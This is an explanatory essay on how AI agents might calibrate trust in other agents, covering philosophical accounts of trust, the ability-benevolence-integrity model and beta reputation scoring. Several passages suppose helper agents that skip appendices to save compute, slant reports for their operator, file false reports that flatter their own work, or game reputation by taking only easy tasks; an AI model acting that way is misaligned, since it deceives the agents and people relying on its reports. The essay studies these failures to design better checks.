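# Context-Dependent and Domain-Specific Trust Between AI Agents

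## What it means for one agent to trust another with a task

Trust between AI agents is one agent's expectation that another will do a particular task well. It matters whenever the first agent can choose between using the other's work unchecked, checking it, and doing without it. An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that can also act through software tools. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of such systems, describes the loop in which they run. The model writes a structured request, for example to read a file or send an email. Separate software carries out the request, and the result joins the text from which the model chooses its next step. Each step therefore depends on what the model has read so far, including anything other agents have sent it, rather than following a sequence fixed in advance.

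### Delegating, advising and checking

Delegation is the most familiar way for one agent to depend on another. A coordinating agent, or orchestrator, splits a job into parts and assigns them to sub-agents, which may split their own parts again. For example, to review a supplier, an orchestrator might have one sub-agent pull payment records from a database and another summarize the contracts.

An agent can also keep the task and ask another model for advice. Anthropic's advisor tool lets its model Claude consult a second, usually stronger model before it commits to an approach, when it keeps hitting the same error, or before it declares a task complete. The advisor receives the whole conversation, including every tool call and its result, and returns guidance that Claude applies before it continues. Sample code in Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation pairs Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus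 5.5 as its advisor. Consultations cost money, and developers can cap the number per request, according to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*.

The third arrangement is checking. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that sends a team of agents to inspect each pull request, which is a proposed change to code. The agents look for bugs in parallel, then verify the ones they find to filter out false alarms. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, though that figure doesn't measure how many of the comments were right. A human still approves the changes. The company therefore relies on the agents to find bugs but not to decide what ships, and any useful account of trust has to allow for that kind of limit.

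### A trusts B to do X

The standard philosophical account of trust includes what one party trusts the other to do. The political theorist Russell Hardin wrote in 2002 that "trust is generally a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X". A, the trustor, relies on B, the trustee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes Hardin's line alongside two variants, in which A trusts B with some valued thing or in a domain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plants while you are on holiday but not to look after your daughter.

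When agent A trusts agent B with a task, A counts on B to be both competent and willing, and accepts the risk that B will turn out not to be. (Organizational psychologists instead divide the grounds for trust into ability, benevolence and integrity.) Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, whose theory of trust has been influential in research on multi-agent systems, add the goal that A wants B's action to serve. The goal affects how much a mistake matters. An error in a contract summary matters far more if A is using the summary to decide whether to sign than if A is using it to label a file. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield et al., 2025) uses Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory to prompt language models to assess the trust between a professor and a student.

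A minority of philosophers hold that "A trusts B" is more basic than "A trusts B to do X". Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, argues for this partly from the way people talk. Someone who trusts a friend will trust the friend to do some things, but not everything. No particular thing has to be among them, and no list of them captures the attitude. Trusting a friend also implies trusting the friend to do something or other, whereas trusting a stranger to return a pen implies little about how one regards the stranger in general.

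Faulkner finds more support in distrust. He trusts his car mechanic to give an honest quote but not to deliver the mail. This is not distrust, because delivering mail is not the mechanic's job. But if he could no longer presume that the quote was honest, he would distrust the mechanic, and he takes this to show that the presumption was already an attitude towards the person. His last piece of evidence is that a baby can trust its mother without thinking about what she has undertaken to do. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton reach a similar position by comparing trust with love and friendship. They point out that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as a relation between Antony, Cleopatra and some third thing.

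Defenders of the three-place view can reply with Katherine Hawley's proposal that trusting someone in general is just relying on them to meet whatever commitments they have. *Trust within Limits* (2018) instead treats "X trusts Y in domain D" as the basic notion, on the ground that wise trust distinguishes finely between domains.

An agent deciding whether to rely on one summary does not need to settle this debate. Its evidence comes from individual tasks, and even if trust is best explained by starting with a general attitude towards the helper, that attitude would not determine what to do about the summary. One of Faulkner's examples does apply to AI agents, though. A man asks to borrow a friend's car for a plan that can only end badly, and the friend refuses. The friend has not done what the man trusted him to do, but he has acted in a trustworthy way. A helper told to summarize a contract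 is in much the same position if it reports a missing page instead. The X in "A trusts B to do X" therefore has to cover what the trustor wants as well as the literal request. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the other agent can execute a task in line with "explicit constraints and implicit intent".

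### Trustworthiness, reliance, reputation and authorization

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, who can reasonably be wrong about whether the trustee is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which can rest on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, in which the trustee really is trustworthy. Suppose a helper has correctly summarized thirty leases that all followed one template. The next lease follows a different template, but the coordinator has no way of knowing this. The coordinator can reasonably expect a good summary, even though the helper may be hopeless at anything except the first template. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the trustee will actually perform, and good evidence makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

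Reliance is depending on another's work or advice. Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus something else, but disagree about what. For Annette Baier it is an expectation of goodwill, which is why a friend can betray us but an alarm clock can only disappoint us. For Hawley it is commitment. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you rely on the colleague, but you have no complaint on a day without leftovers, because nobody promised you any. It is unclear what goodwill or betrayal would mean for a software agent. Faulkner's thinner notion of predictive trust, which is relying on someone in the belief that they will do what you need, applies more easily. For AI agents it helps to separate the two parts of this notion, calling the belief "trust" and the act "reliance", because one can occur without the other.

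An agent can rely on another without trusting it. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* gives the example of an airline passenger who relies on a pilot to get from New York to London, and so also relies on the ground crew that maintains the plane, whether or not the passenger knows about the crew. Trust does not pass down the chain like this, since you can trust someone who trusts a person you distrust. Similarly, if a helper passes a contract to a third agent without telling the coordinator, the coordinator relies on that agent but has no beliefs about it. An agent may also think poorly of a helper and still use its draft, because an error would do little harm.

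An agent that checks another agent's work relies on that agent less but may trust it just as much. A coordinator that verifies every clause of a helper's summary no longer depends on the helper for accuracy, however highly it rates the helper. Between people, checking may also weaken the trust itself. Baier called trust a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then follows the friend's car the whole way, and who hardly seems to trust the friend any more.

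Debnath and colleagues describe reputation as a group's shared opinion and trust as an individual's judgement. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and they point out that an agent can game this history by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Its record would be accurate and spotless, but a trustor with a difficult task would still have little reason to trust it. Their use of "trust" is slightly inconsistent, since they define it as a degree of belief but later describe it as the private, context-dependent threshold that a delegator sets. The belief concerns how likely the helper is to succeed, while the threshold is how likely success must be before relying on the helper makes sense, which depends on how serious failure would be.

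Authorization is permission to act, granted through credentials and access rights that let an agent read a file, spend money or delete a record. An agent can have permission without deserving trust. Security researchers' standard example is the "confused deputy", an agent that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid credentials, causing damage even though every permission check passes. The reverse is also common, since a coordinator may have complete confidence in a helper's database queries and still give it read-only access. Trust can be a reason for granting permission. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents with little trust should face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, and that an agent delegating a subtask should pass on only the permissions the subtask requires.

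Current software often fails to separate trusting an agent from limiting what it can do. According to *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), agent frameworks leave it to the model itself to control who may do what, although the model is the least trustworthy part of the system. Of four popular frameworks, three shipped with no confinement, meaning no hard limits on what an agent can reach, and the fourth had only partial confinement. A language model's opinion of another agent, even if well founded, is a poor substitute for these limits.

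### Domain, stakes and context

A domain is a kind of task within which past performance helps predict future performance, so its boundaries are a question of fact. Whether sales queries and payroll queries belong to the same domain depends on whether success on the first predicts success on the second, not on whether a programmer would call both database work.

Stakes are what the trustor loses if the trustee fails, compared with the cost of checking or of doing without the trustee. An error that would cost $100 is well worth guarding against when a check costs ten cents, but hardly worth it when a check costs $500. Several of the task features that Tomašev and colleagues list affect either the possible loss or the cost of checking. Criticality, the severity of the consequences, raises the possible loss. So does irreversibility, because nobody can recall a financial trade or an email to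 a client, whereas a draft can still be corrected. Verifiability affects the cost of checking. Software can test a formal mathematical proof automatically, but validating open-ended research takes expensive labour.

Domain and stakes can vary independently. A helper might write a database query to count last month's website visitors for a chat message, or an equally simple one to select customer accounts for permanent deletion. The domain and the evidence about the helper are the same, but a mistake in the second query could cause a much larger loss. Tasks with equal stakes can also belong to different domains. A wrong payment total and a misread termination clause might each cost a firm $10,000, but a long record of correct queries would be strong evidence about the first task and perhaps none about the second. In practice, domain and stakes often change together, because the most valuable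 contracts tend to be long and unusual. An agent that treats a large contract as an ordinary one for more money may therefore misjudge the domain as well as the stakes.

Context is the broadest of these terms. It covers everything about a situation that should affect how much to rely on the trustee, including domain, stakes, incentives and time. For example, the trustee may gain by cutting corners, or the evidence about it may date from before its underlying model was replaced.

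### A helper with two track records

Suppose a coordinating agent has seen a helper get 45 of 50 database queries and 2 of 4 contract summaries right. These counts are the helper's track record in each domain. The helper now delivers a new contract summary, and the coordinator must decide whether to use it unchecked.

The agent succeeded in 47 of 54 attempts overall, or 87%, but almost all of those attempts were queries. Its success rate on summaries was 50%, based on only four cases, and one different outcome would have made it 25% or 75%. Skill with databases may indicate some general competence, or it may be unrelated to reading contracts. The counts also don't measure how much harm a wrong summary would do or how much work it would take to check one. The coordinator may be permitted to use the summary, but permission doesn't make the summary reliable, and any good reputation the agent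 has among other agents might also be based on queries.

How should an agent represent what it has seen of a helper so that it gives the right weight to each of fifty queries, four summaries and the severity of a mistake? And how can an evaluator test whether an LLM-based agent relies on others as much as this evidence warrants?

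## Why a trustee might fail: ability, benevolence and integrity

The helper with two track records got two of its four contract summaries wrong. It may have been unable to follow the contracts, or it may have skipped the appendices to save on computing costs. If another company runs it, it may have left out a clause that its operator wanted to hide. Trouble with contracts has little bearing on database queries, but a helper that skips work or serves someone else's interests could do the same with a query.

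In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave organizational psychology its best-known way of sorting such explanations. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. The trustor accepts this because it expects the trustee to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor the trustee. Three perceived qualities of the trustee feed this willingness:

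- Ability is the set of skills that lets the trustee get results within some specific domain.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to this particular trustor, apart from any profit in it. A mentor who helps a protégé without having to is the standard example.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who faithfully follows the principle of making money at any cost has no integrity in this sense, unless the trustor approves of that principle.

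Mayer and colleagues note a parallel in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where a speaker's credibility rests on seeming intelligent, honest and well disposed towards the listener.

Trust depends partly on the trustor's general propensity to trust, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a stable trait. This propensity matters most before the trustor has any evidence about the trustee. Two language models could differ in it, with one accepting an unfamiliar agent's first answer and the other rechecking every line. Perceived risk is a separate input, covering what the trustor could gain or lose for reasons unrelated to this trustee. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the trustor relies on the trustee, which Mayer and colleagues call "risk taking in relationship". The trustor then revises its view of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on which it credits or blames for the outcome.

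On this account, predictability alone does not produce trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, so employees keep bad news to themselves. Cooperation does not prove trust either. An employee may distrust a colleague but still work smoothly with him because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming the employee.

### What carries over from one task to another

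Mayer and colleagues call trust domain-specific because ability is. A technical expert may deserve trust with an analysis but be poor at dealing with people, so a manager would not send them to make contact with an important customer. They do not tie integrity to particular tasks. They expect it to matter most early in a relationship, because a trustor can learn about it from third parties before dealing much with the trustee. This reasoning assumes that a trustee's honesty towards others predicts honesty towards the trustor. On this view, a coordinator should keep separate counts for queries and summaries, but should lower its trust in an agent in both domains if the agent fabricates a result in either.

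One of Mayer and colleagues' examples complicates this view. A highly able manager has treated other people dishonestly but is devoted to one employee, and repeatedly finds resources for that employee at others' expense. The employee has seen only loyalty but may wonder how long it will last. Mayer and colleagues leave open whether the employee will trust the manager, and say that this depends partly on the employee's propensity to trust.

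A study of schoolchildren also suggests that honesty is less general than people assume. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of children opportunities to cheat, and found that cheating in one situation only weakly predicted cheating in another. Integrity probably carries over best when the temptation is the same in both domains. If an agent's operator earns a fee per completed task, the agent has the same reason to skimp on queries as on summaries. But if the operator earns a commission from one supplier, the agent has a reason to slant only its reports on that supplier.

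A trustee can seem to lack integrity for innocent reasons. Mayer and colleagues describe a middle manager who seems to contradict earlier decisions until employees learn that the manager's superiors ordered the change. An AI agent could look inconsistent in the same way if its operator rewrote its instructions halfway through a job. A trustee's ability can also change while its skills stay the same. For example, a mentor who could once advance a protégé's career may no longer be able to after a change in top management.

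In *Trust and Distrust* (1998), Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies define trust as confident positive expectations about another's conduct and distrust as confident negative ones. They argue that, because relationships are varied within themselves, these are separate dimensions rather than two ends of one scale. Someone can therefore have both high trust and high distrust in a business partner, relying on the partner's technical judgement while watching them closely over money. Both can also be low, as with a new acquaintance.

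This separates two kinds of helper that could both get a middling score on a single scale. A coordinator may have good evidence that one helper gets totals right but invents clause numbers, and no evidence about another. Only the first calls for a specific precaution. But trust and distrust may not need separate dimensions if the trustor keeps separate expectations about totals and clause numbers, since "A trusts B to do X and distrusts B to do Y" describes the first helper well enough.

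### How much each quality counts

Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) tested the model in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* by pooling 132 independent samples of adults in work-like settings. The table gives a correlation and a weight for each factor. The correlation, which they corrected for unreliable measurement, is between trust and that factor alone. The weight is the difference in trust, in standard deviations, between trustors who are one standard deviation apart on that factor but equal on the other three.

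| Factor | Correlation with trust | Weight with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.27 | 0.12 |

All four weights were statistically significant, so none of the three qualities was redundant, and propensity still mattered once people could judge the trustee. Trust correlated at 0.42 with risk taking, which included delegating an important task and choosing not to monitor someone.

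The weights are much smaller than the correlations because the three qualities are themselves strongly correlated, at 0.62 to 0.68. People who think a colleague is able usually think the colleague is honest and kind too. The qualities may actually go together in people, or a good impression of one may improve impressions of the others. Colquitt and colleagues suspect that survey respondents struggle to keep the distinctions in mind. If so, a human trustor's rating of someone's integrity is partly a rating of their competence, and would be a less reliable guide in a new domain than the theory implies.

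The averages also hide large differences between settings. Integrity had a correlation of 0.67 with trust in leaders but only 0.13 with trust in coworkers, although the coworker figure comes from four samples. Many of the underlying studies took both measures from the same person at the same time, which can inflate correlations and doesn't show what causes what. The data also describe what makes people trust, which may differ from what should make them trust. The low weight on integrity is therefore no reason for a coordinator to care little about whether a helper's reports are true.

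### Why one lie can outweigh many honest reports

People weigh evidence about competence differently from evidence about integrity. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) draws on earlier research to explain why. People assume that only a competent person can perform excellently but that anyone can have a bad day, so they give one success a lot of weight and one failure little. When judging honesty, they give one dishonest act a lot of weight and one honest act little. Dishonest people also behave honestly when it pays or when someone is watching, but people assume that only a dishonest person would embezzle.

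Bayes' rule gives the same pattern under suitable assumptions. Suppose competent agents succeed at a hard task 60% of the time and incompetent ones 3%, and a trustor starts at 50% on whether an agent is competent. One success raises this to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.03), or 95%, while one failure lowers it only to 29%. Suppose also that honest agents file a false report 0.1% of the time and dishonest ones 10%. From the same 50% start, one true report raises the probability of honesty to 53%, while one false report cuts it to 1%. These figures are invented, and the result for competence depends on the task being hard. If incompetent agents usually succeed too, a failure is stronger evidence than a success.

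Kim and colleagues tested what this implies for repairing trust. In their first study, 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a filmed job interview. The recruiter mentioned an accusation that the candidate had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax code well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

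An apology generally worked better than a denial after the accusation of incompetence, and the reverse was true after the accusation of dishonesty. This pattern appeared in students' ratings of the candidate's integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or in a general measure of their willingness to take a risk on her.

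In a second study, 444 students also read an official ruling that the candidate was guilty or innocent. The pattern held on four of the five measures, though the effect was small for hiring and responsibilities. Trust was generally lower when the ruling contradicted the candidate's response. Yet candidates who were guilty of deliberate misfiling and had lied about it scored about as well on most measures as those who had admitted it. Kim and colleagues call this result irrational.

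These experiments, in which students judged a stranger from a video, test a consequence of the asymmetry rather than the asymmetry itself. According to Fuoli et al., experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found that denial can work better than apology when the accusation concerns integrity. Results for organizations are more mixed. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 participants, an apology benefited from seeming more credible than a refusal or an excuse but was less successful in other respects.

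The tax return was the same in every condition. Only the explanation differed, and it changed which response restored trust. In a pilot study with 71 students, ratings of both competence and integrity fell after an accusation about either one, though Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because the film stopped before the candidate could answer.

### Does a single probability hide too much?

If the reason for a failure matters this much, a coordinator that stores only "80% likely to succeed" seems to lose important information. Castelfranchi and Falcone made this objection in the title of a 2000 paper, *Trust Is Much More Than Subjective Probability*. In their theory, trust combines separate beliefs about the trustee's competence, its willingness and the outside conditions. A single number merges these beliefs, although a trustor would respond differently to doubts about each. Debnath and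 colleagues agree in their pilot study, arguing that numerical models built on past performance work in structured settings but miss goals, intentions and context.

Castelfranchi and Falcone oppose a view that goes back to the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In a 1988 definition that Mayer and colleagues quote, trusting someone means thinking the probability that they will do something "beneficial or at least not detrimental to us" is high enough to consider cooperating with them. Mayer and colleagues object that this blurs trust with cooperation and leaves out vulnerability. Castelfranchi and Falcone's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply to any definition of trust as a single probability.

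Suppose two helpers each summarize 80% of contracts correctly. Helper A succeeds on 95% of standard contracts but only 35% of unusual ones, and three quarters of its contracts have been standard. Helper B can read any contract, but it skips the appendices one time in five, whatever the contract, and gets the summary wrong whenever it does. If the next contract is unusual, A has a 35% chance of success and B still has an 80% chance. Announcing that someone will check the appendices might bring B close to 100%, but would not help A. The overall rate of 80% is accurate for both helpers, but it is almost useless for deciding which one to choose or whether to announce a check.

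A probabilist can accept all of this. Gambetta's probability is about a particular action, so a trustor can ask how likely success is given an unusual contract or an announced check. Once the trustor has the right conditional probabilities, it no longer needs the labels "incompetent" and "lazy".

That answers the objection in principle, but a coordinator with four summaries on record can't estimate success rates for every type of contract and every kind of supervision. It needs some idea of why the helper fails in order to guess which conditions matter. Castelfranchi and Falcone are therefore right that one number is too few, and the remedy is to keep several probabilities for different conditions. Their own alternative requires representing an agent's beliefs and goals in software. Debnath and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard and that traditional symbolic methods often fail in changing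 environments.

### Benevolence and integrity in an AI agent

Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust for trustees who seem to act with volition towards the trustor. Under this definition, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. An AI agent seems to have more volition than the weather but less than a human colleague, and of the three qualities, only ability clearly applies to it.

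People seem to think of benevolence as distinct from other aspects of trust. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) reports a study in which 92 participants sorted 41 trust-related terms into groups of their own choosing. Their five most common labels matched the four dimensions of an earlier scale plus benevolence. This shows how people organize the vocabulary of trust, but not whether a machine can be benevolent.

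A trustor can use a thinner notion of benevolence, namely how much weight an agent's behaviour gives to the trustor's interests when they conflict with someone else's. This depends heavily on who runs the agent and what they have told it to do. A purchasing agent and a sales agent could use the same underlying model and be equally able, yet favour different parties. Like benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' account, this is specific to a relationship, so a good report from the seller's other agents is weak evidence of how the sales agent will treat a buyer.

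Integrity can similarly mean keeping to acceptable rules across situations, such as reporting only work actually done and staying within the permissions granted. Mayer and colleagues list agreement between words and actions as one sign of integrity, and this is often easy to test in software. If a helper reports that it read all forty pages of a contract, its user can check the report against a log of the files it opened.

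Interpreting a mismatch is harder. The helper may have written a false sentence by mistake, which is a fault of ability, or because its training rewarded reports that sound complete. The pattern of errors can help distinguish the two. Honest mistakes should make the helper look worse about as often as better, so false reports that nearly always make it look better suggest something closer to a lack of integrity. Good conduct under close supervision is little evidence of trustworthiness, because a trustor may attribute it to the controls, as Mayer and colleagues observe of employees.

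It is uncertain whether such integrity carries across domains. Two agents built on one model share whatever habits its training instilled, which is a reason to expect the same fault in both. But *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which prompts or further training pushed models into manipulative or sycophantic behaviour. A person's character rarely changes with the wording of a request, but a language model's behaviour can, so the domain in which it is trusted might have to include the instructions it is working under.

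An apology also means much less when it comes from a language model. Kim and colleagues reason that an apology helps because it signals an intention to do better. A language model can apologize easily, and if it keeps no memory of the episode and nobody changes its instructions, its next attempt will be no different.

### How language models weigh the same qualities

An LLM acting as trustor has learned from human writing, so it might have picked up something like the human pattern. Lerman and Dover (2026), in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, ran 43,200 simulated experiments with five models across five scenarios and compared the results with those of about 1,000 people. They varied the competence, benevolence, integrity and demographic details of the person the model had to judge.

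In most cases, the models trusted people more when the descriptions made them more trustworthy. The models kept the three qualities more separate than the human participants did. This could help a trustor work out which lessons carry over to another domain, given how strongly the qualities correlate in Colquitt and colleagues' data. But age, religion and gender also affected trust in some cases, especially in financial scenarios, and the models differed from one another. In the Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People*, Dover warns against assuming that such systems judge people as we do.

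The trustees in this study were human, and the models received descriptions of their qualities. A coordinator judging another agent usually has to infer those qualities from outcomes, such as two wrong summaries out of four. A model that combines stated qualities sensibly may still be unable to infer them from outcomes.

Debnath and colleagues instead examined the internal activations of GPT-J-6B, a small open model. For each concept, such as competence, GPT-4o wrote a hundred one-line stories in which one of two software engineers, Katherine and Alice, showed it towards the other, and a hundred showing the opposite. The researchers ran the stories through GPT-J, averaged its activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for the concept in the model's activation space. They then compared each direction with the one for trust using cosine similarity,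 which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. As a benchmark, they compared 60 mostly emotional concepts with one another and counted a similarity above 0.6, roughly the top fifth of these comparisons, as strong.

Of five human theories of trust, Castelfranchi and Falcone's had the highest average similarity to trust, at 0.73 across its ten concepts, eight of which passed the threshold. Stephen Marsh's computational model, which treats trust as a probability, was second at 0.70. Mayer and colleagues' model was last at 0.45. Within that model, ability scored 0.86 and integrity 0.56, but benevolence scored −0.14 and risk −0.85.

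The Mayer model's low score depends a good deal on how the researchers translated it. They represented risk with stories in which Katherine is willing to take a risk to help Alice, which is different from being vulnerable to Alice's actions. They also included confidence, cooperation and predictability in the model, though Mayer and colleagues carefully distinguished these from trust. Leaving out risk and benevolence would raise the average to about 0.72, level with the highest scores, while keeping only ability, benevolence and integrity would give about 0.42. Because the ranking changes this much with the choice of concepts, it is weak evidence about which theory the language model has learned. The study also covers only one language model, far smaller than current ones, and a similarity between directions does not show that the model uses them when it decides whom to rely on.

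Asking a model directly how much it trusts another agent may be no better. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) built trust between LLMs through live rapport, prewritten scripts or changes to their instructions. They then compared the models' answers to a standard trust questionnaire with how easily the models were persuaded and how willing they were to collaborate financially. The correlation between stated trust and this behaviour ranged from small to strongly negative. A model that says it strongly trusts another agent may therefore be no more inclined to rely on it, and could be less inclined.

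## Beta reputation: turning a track record into a probability

A coordinator can calculate a trust score from a helper's successes and failures instead of asking a language model how much it trusts the helper. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a way to do this for online marketplaces, when sites such as eBay just added up ratings. The method turns counts of good and bad outcomes into a probability distribution over the trustee's underlying success rate.

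### From counts to a distribution

Let p be the helper's unknown success rate on some kind of task, r the number of good outcomes so far and s the number of bad ones. Beta reputation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before there is any evidence. If each task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then a particular sequence of r successes and s failures has probability pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the result so that the total is 1:

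f(p) = pʳ(1 − p)ˢ / ∫₀¹ xʳ(1 − x)ˢ dx

This is the beta distribution Beta(r + 1, s + 1). The integral equals r! s! / (r + s + 1)!, and averaging p over the distribution gives a simple mean:

mean = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The mean is also the probability that the next task will succeed. It equals the raw success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an untried helper scores 0.5. Each new success adds one to the first parameter and each new failure adds one to the second, so the coordinator only has to store two numbers.

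In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 8/10, or 0.8. This is the mean of the beta distribution, although they call it the "most likely value". The distribution peaks at the raw success rate of 7/8, or 0.875.

The spread of the distribution also matters. Wang, Hang and Singh point out in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2011) that a single probability cannot distinguish one good outcome in two from 100 in 200. Both records have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.035. The variance is m(1 − m)/(r + s + 3), where m is the mean, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

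For a single decision with fixed gains and losses, only the mean affects the expected result. The spread shows how far new evidence could move the mean, and so whether testing the helper first might be worthwhile. One more success would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.60 after two tasks but barely change it after 200. *MDForge* (2026), a system in which AI agents design molecular simulations, keeps beta scores for its expert agents but gets at most five usable trials per task. That is too few for the mean to settle, so the scores mainly keep an obviously unreliable expert from counting as much as the others.

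### One record or two

The table applies these formulas to the running example and compares the helper's separate records on queries and contract summaries with a pooled record of both.

| Record | Good | Bad | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 45 | 5 | Beta(46, 6) | 46/52 = 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Contract summaries | 2 | 2 | Beta(3, 3) | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.19 |
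| Pooled | 47 | 7 | Beta(48, 8) | 48/56 = 0.86 | 0.05 |

The new contract summary is probably fine judging by the pooled score, but has only an even chance of being fine judging by the contract record. More queries could widen this gap. If the helper got 45 of its next 50 right, the pooled score would rise to 93/106, or 0.88, although the coordinator would have learned nothing new about how the helper reads contracts.

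Pooling also makes the score look too certain. The contract record alone gives a 95% chance that the helper's success rate on contracts is between 0.15 and 0.85, and only about a 2% chance that it is as high as the pooled score.

Separate records also have drawbacks. Splitting the record discards any evidence the queries provide about contracts, and a coordinator that also separated leases from supply agreements might have only one or two outcomes for each. The beta formula does not determine which tasks belong together, so whoever uses it must decide that first.

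### Adding feedback from several sources

A coordinator with little evidence can draw on other agents' experience. Jøsang and Ismail combine feedback by adding the counts. If a second coordinator has seen the helper get five of six other contracts right, the combined record is 7 good and 3 bad, and the score rises from 0.50 to 8/12, or 0.67. The reports must be independent so that no outcome counts twice. Jøsang and Ismail also give less weight to reports from sources with poor reputations, and allow feedback on more valuable transactions to carry more weight.

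Independence is hard to ensure when language models do the rating. Suppose three models each approve the same contract summary. Adding their reports would record three successes for one piece of work, and all three would be false if the summary left out a clause and none of the models noticed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared models' rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

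Such overlap can make a panel less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A coordinator should therefore count one outcome per task, however many models rated it.

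### Forgetting old evidence

Old evidence can mislead if the helper has changed. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new piece of feedback:

new r = λ × old r + new good feedback

new s = λ × old s + new bad feedback

With λ = 1 the record keeps every outcome, and with λ = 0 it keeps only the latest. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of a trustee that succeeds five times and then fails once. With λ = 1, the failure lowers the score from 6/7, or 0.86, to 6/8, or 0.75. With λ = 0.5, the five successes have a total weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 1.94, which gives a score of 2.94/3.94, or 0.75. The failure then halves the weight of the successes to 0.97 and adds 1 to the bad count. The score falls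 to 1.97/3.97, just under the 0.50 that a trustee with no record would have.

Forgetting also limits confidence. The total weight of the evidence can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 outcomes when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9. So an agent that never fails cannot score above 0.75 in the first case or 0.92 in the second.

An agent that keeps several records on a helper must also decide when to age each one. If every completed task aged all of the helper's records at λ = 0.9, fifty queries would cut the weight of an earlier contract summary to about half a percent of its original value. Ageing the contract record only when a new contract arrives avoids this, but year-old evidence could then still have its full weight. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, instead age ratings once per time period, so the score of an agent that nobody has rated recently drifts back towards the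 default.

ElSalamouny and colleagues worked out when forgetting helps. They modelled a trustee that moves at random among hidden states, each with its own success rate, and derived a formula for the score's long-run error, measured as the average squared gap between the score and the true chance of success on the next task. They proved that as λ approaches 1, the expected score approaches the trustee's average success rate over all its states. If the trustee never changes state, the error also approaches zero, so forgetting is a mistake because it discards good evidence.

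To study changing trustees, they applied the formula to an example with four states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. When the trustee was more likely to leave its current state than stay, the error was lowest with almost no forgetting, because the long-run average predicted the next outcome better than recent outcomes did. Forgetting helped when the trustee usually stayed in the same state, but the best λ depended on how stable it was. At more than 90% stability, the error was very sensitive to the choice of λ.

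This analysis covers trustees that keep returning to the same states, so it does not show how fast a score recovers after one permanent change, such as an operator switching to a new model. It also leaves open how to choose λ in practice. Buchegger and Le Boudec had suggested 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of outcomes over which behaviour stays stable, but gave no way to estimate m, as ElSalamouny and colleagues note.

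Wang and colleagues calculate the discount on past evidence instead of setting it by hand. Their method treats the trustee's past record as if it were another agent making predictions. When new outcomes arrive, it compares them with the record and gives the past more weight if they match and less if they don't. Comparisons based on little evidence have less effect.

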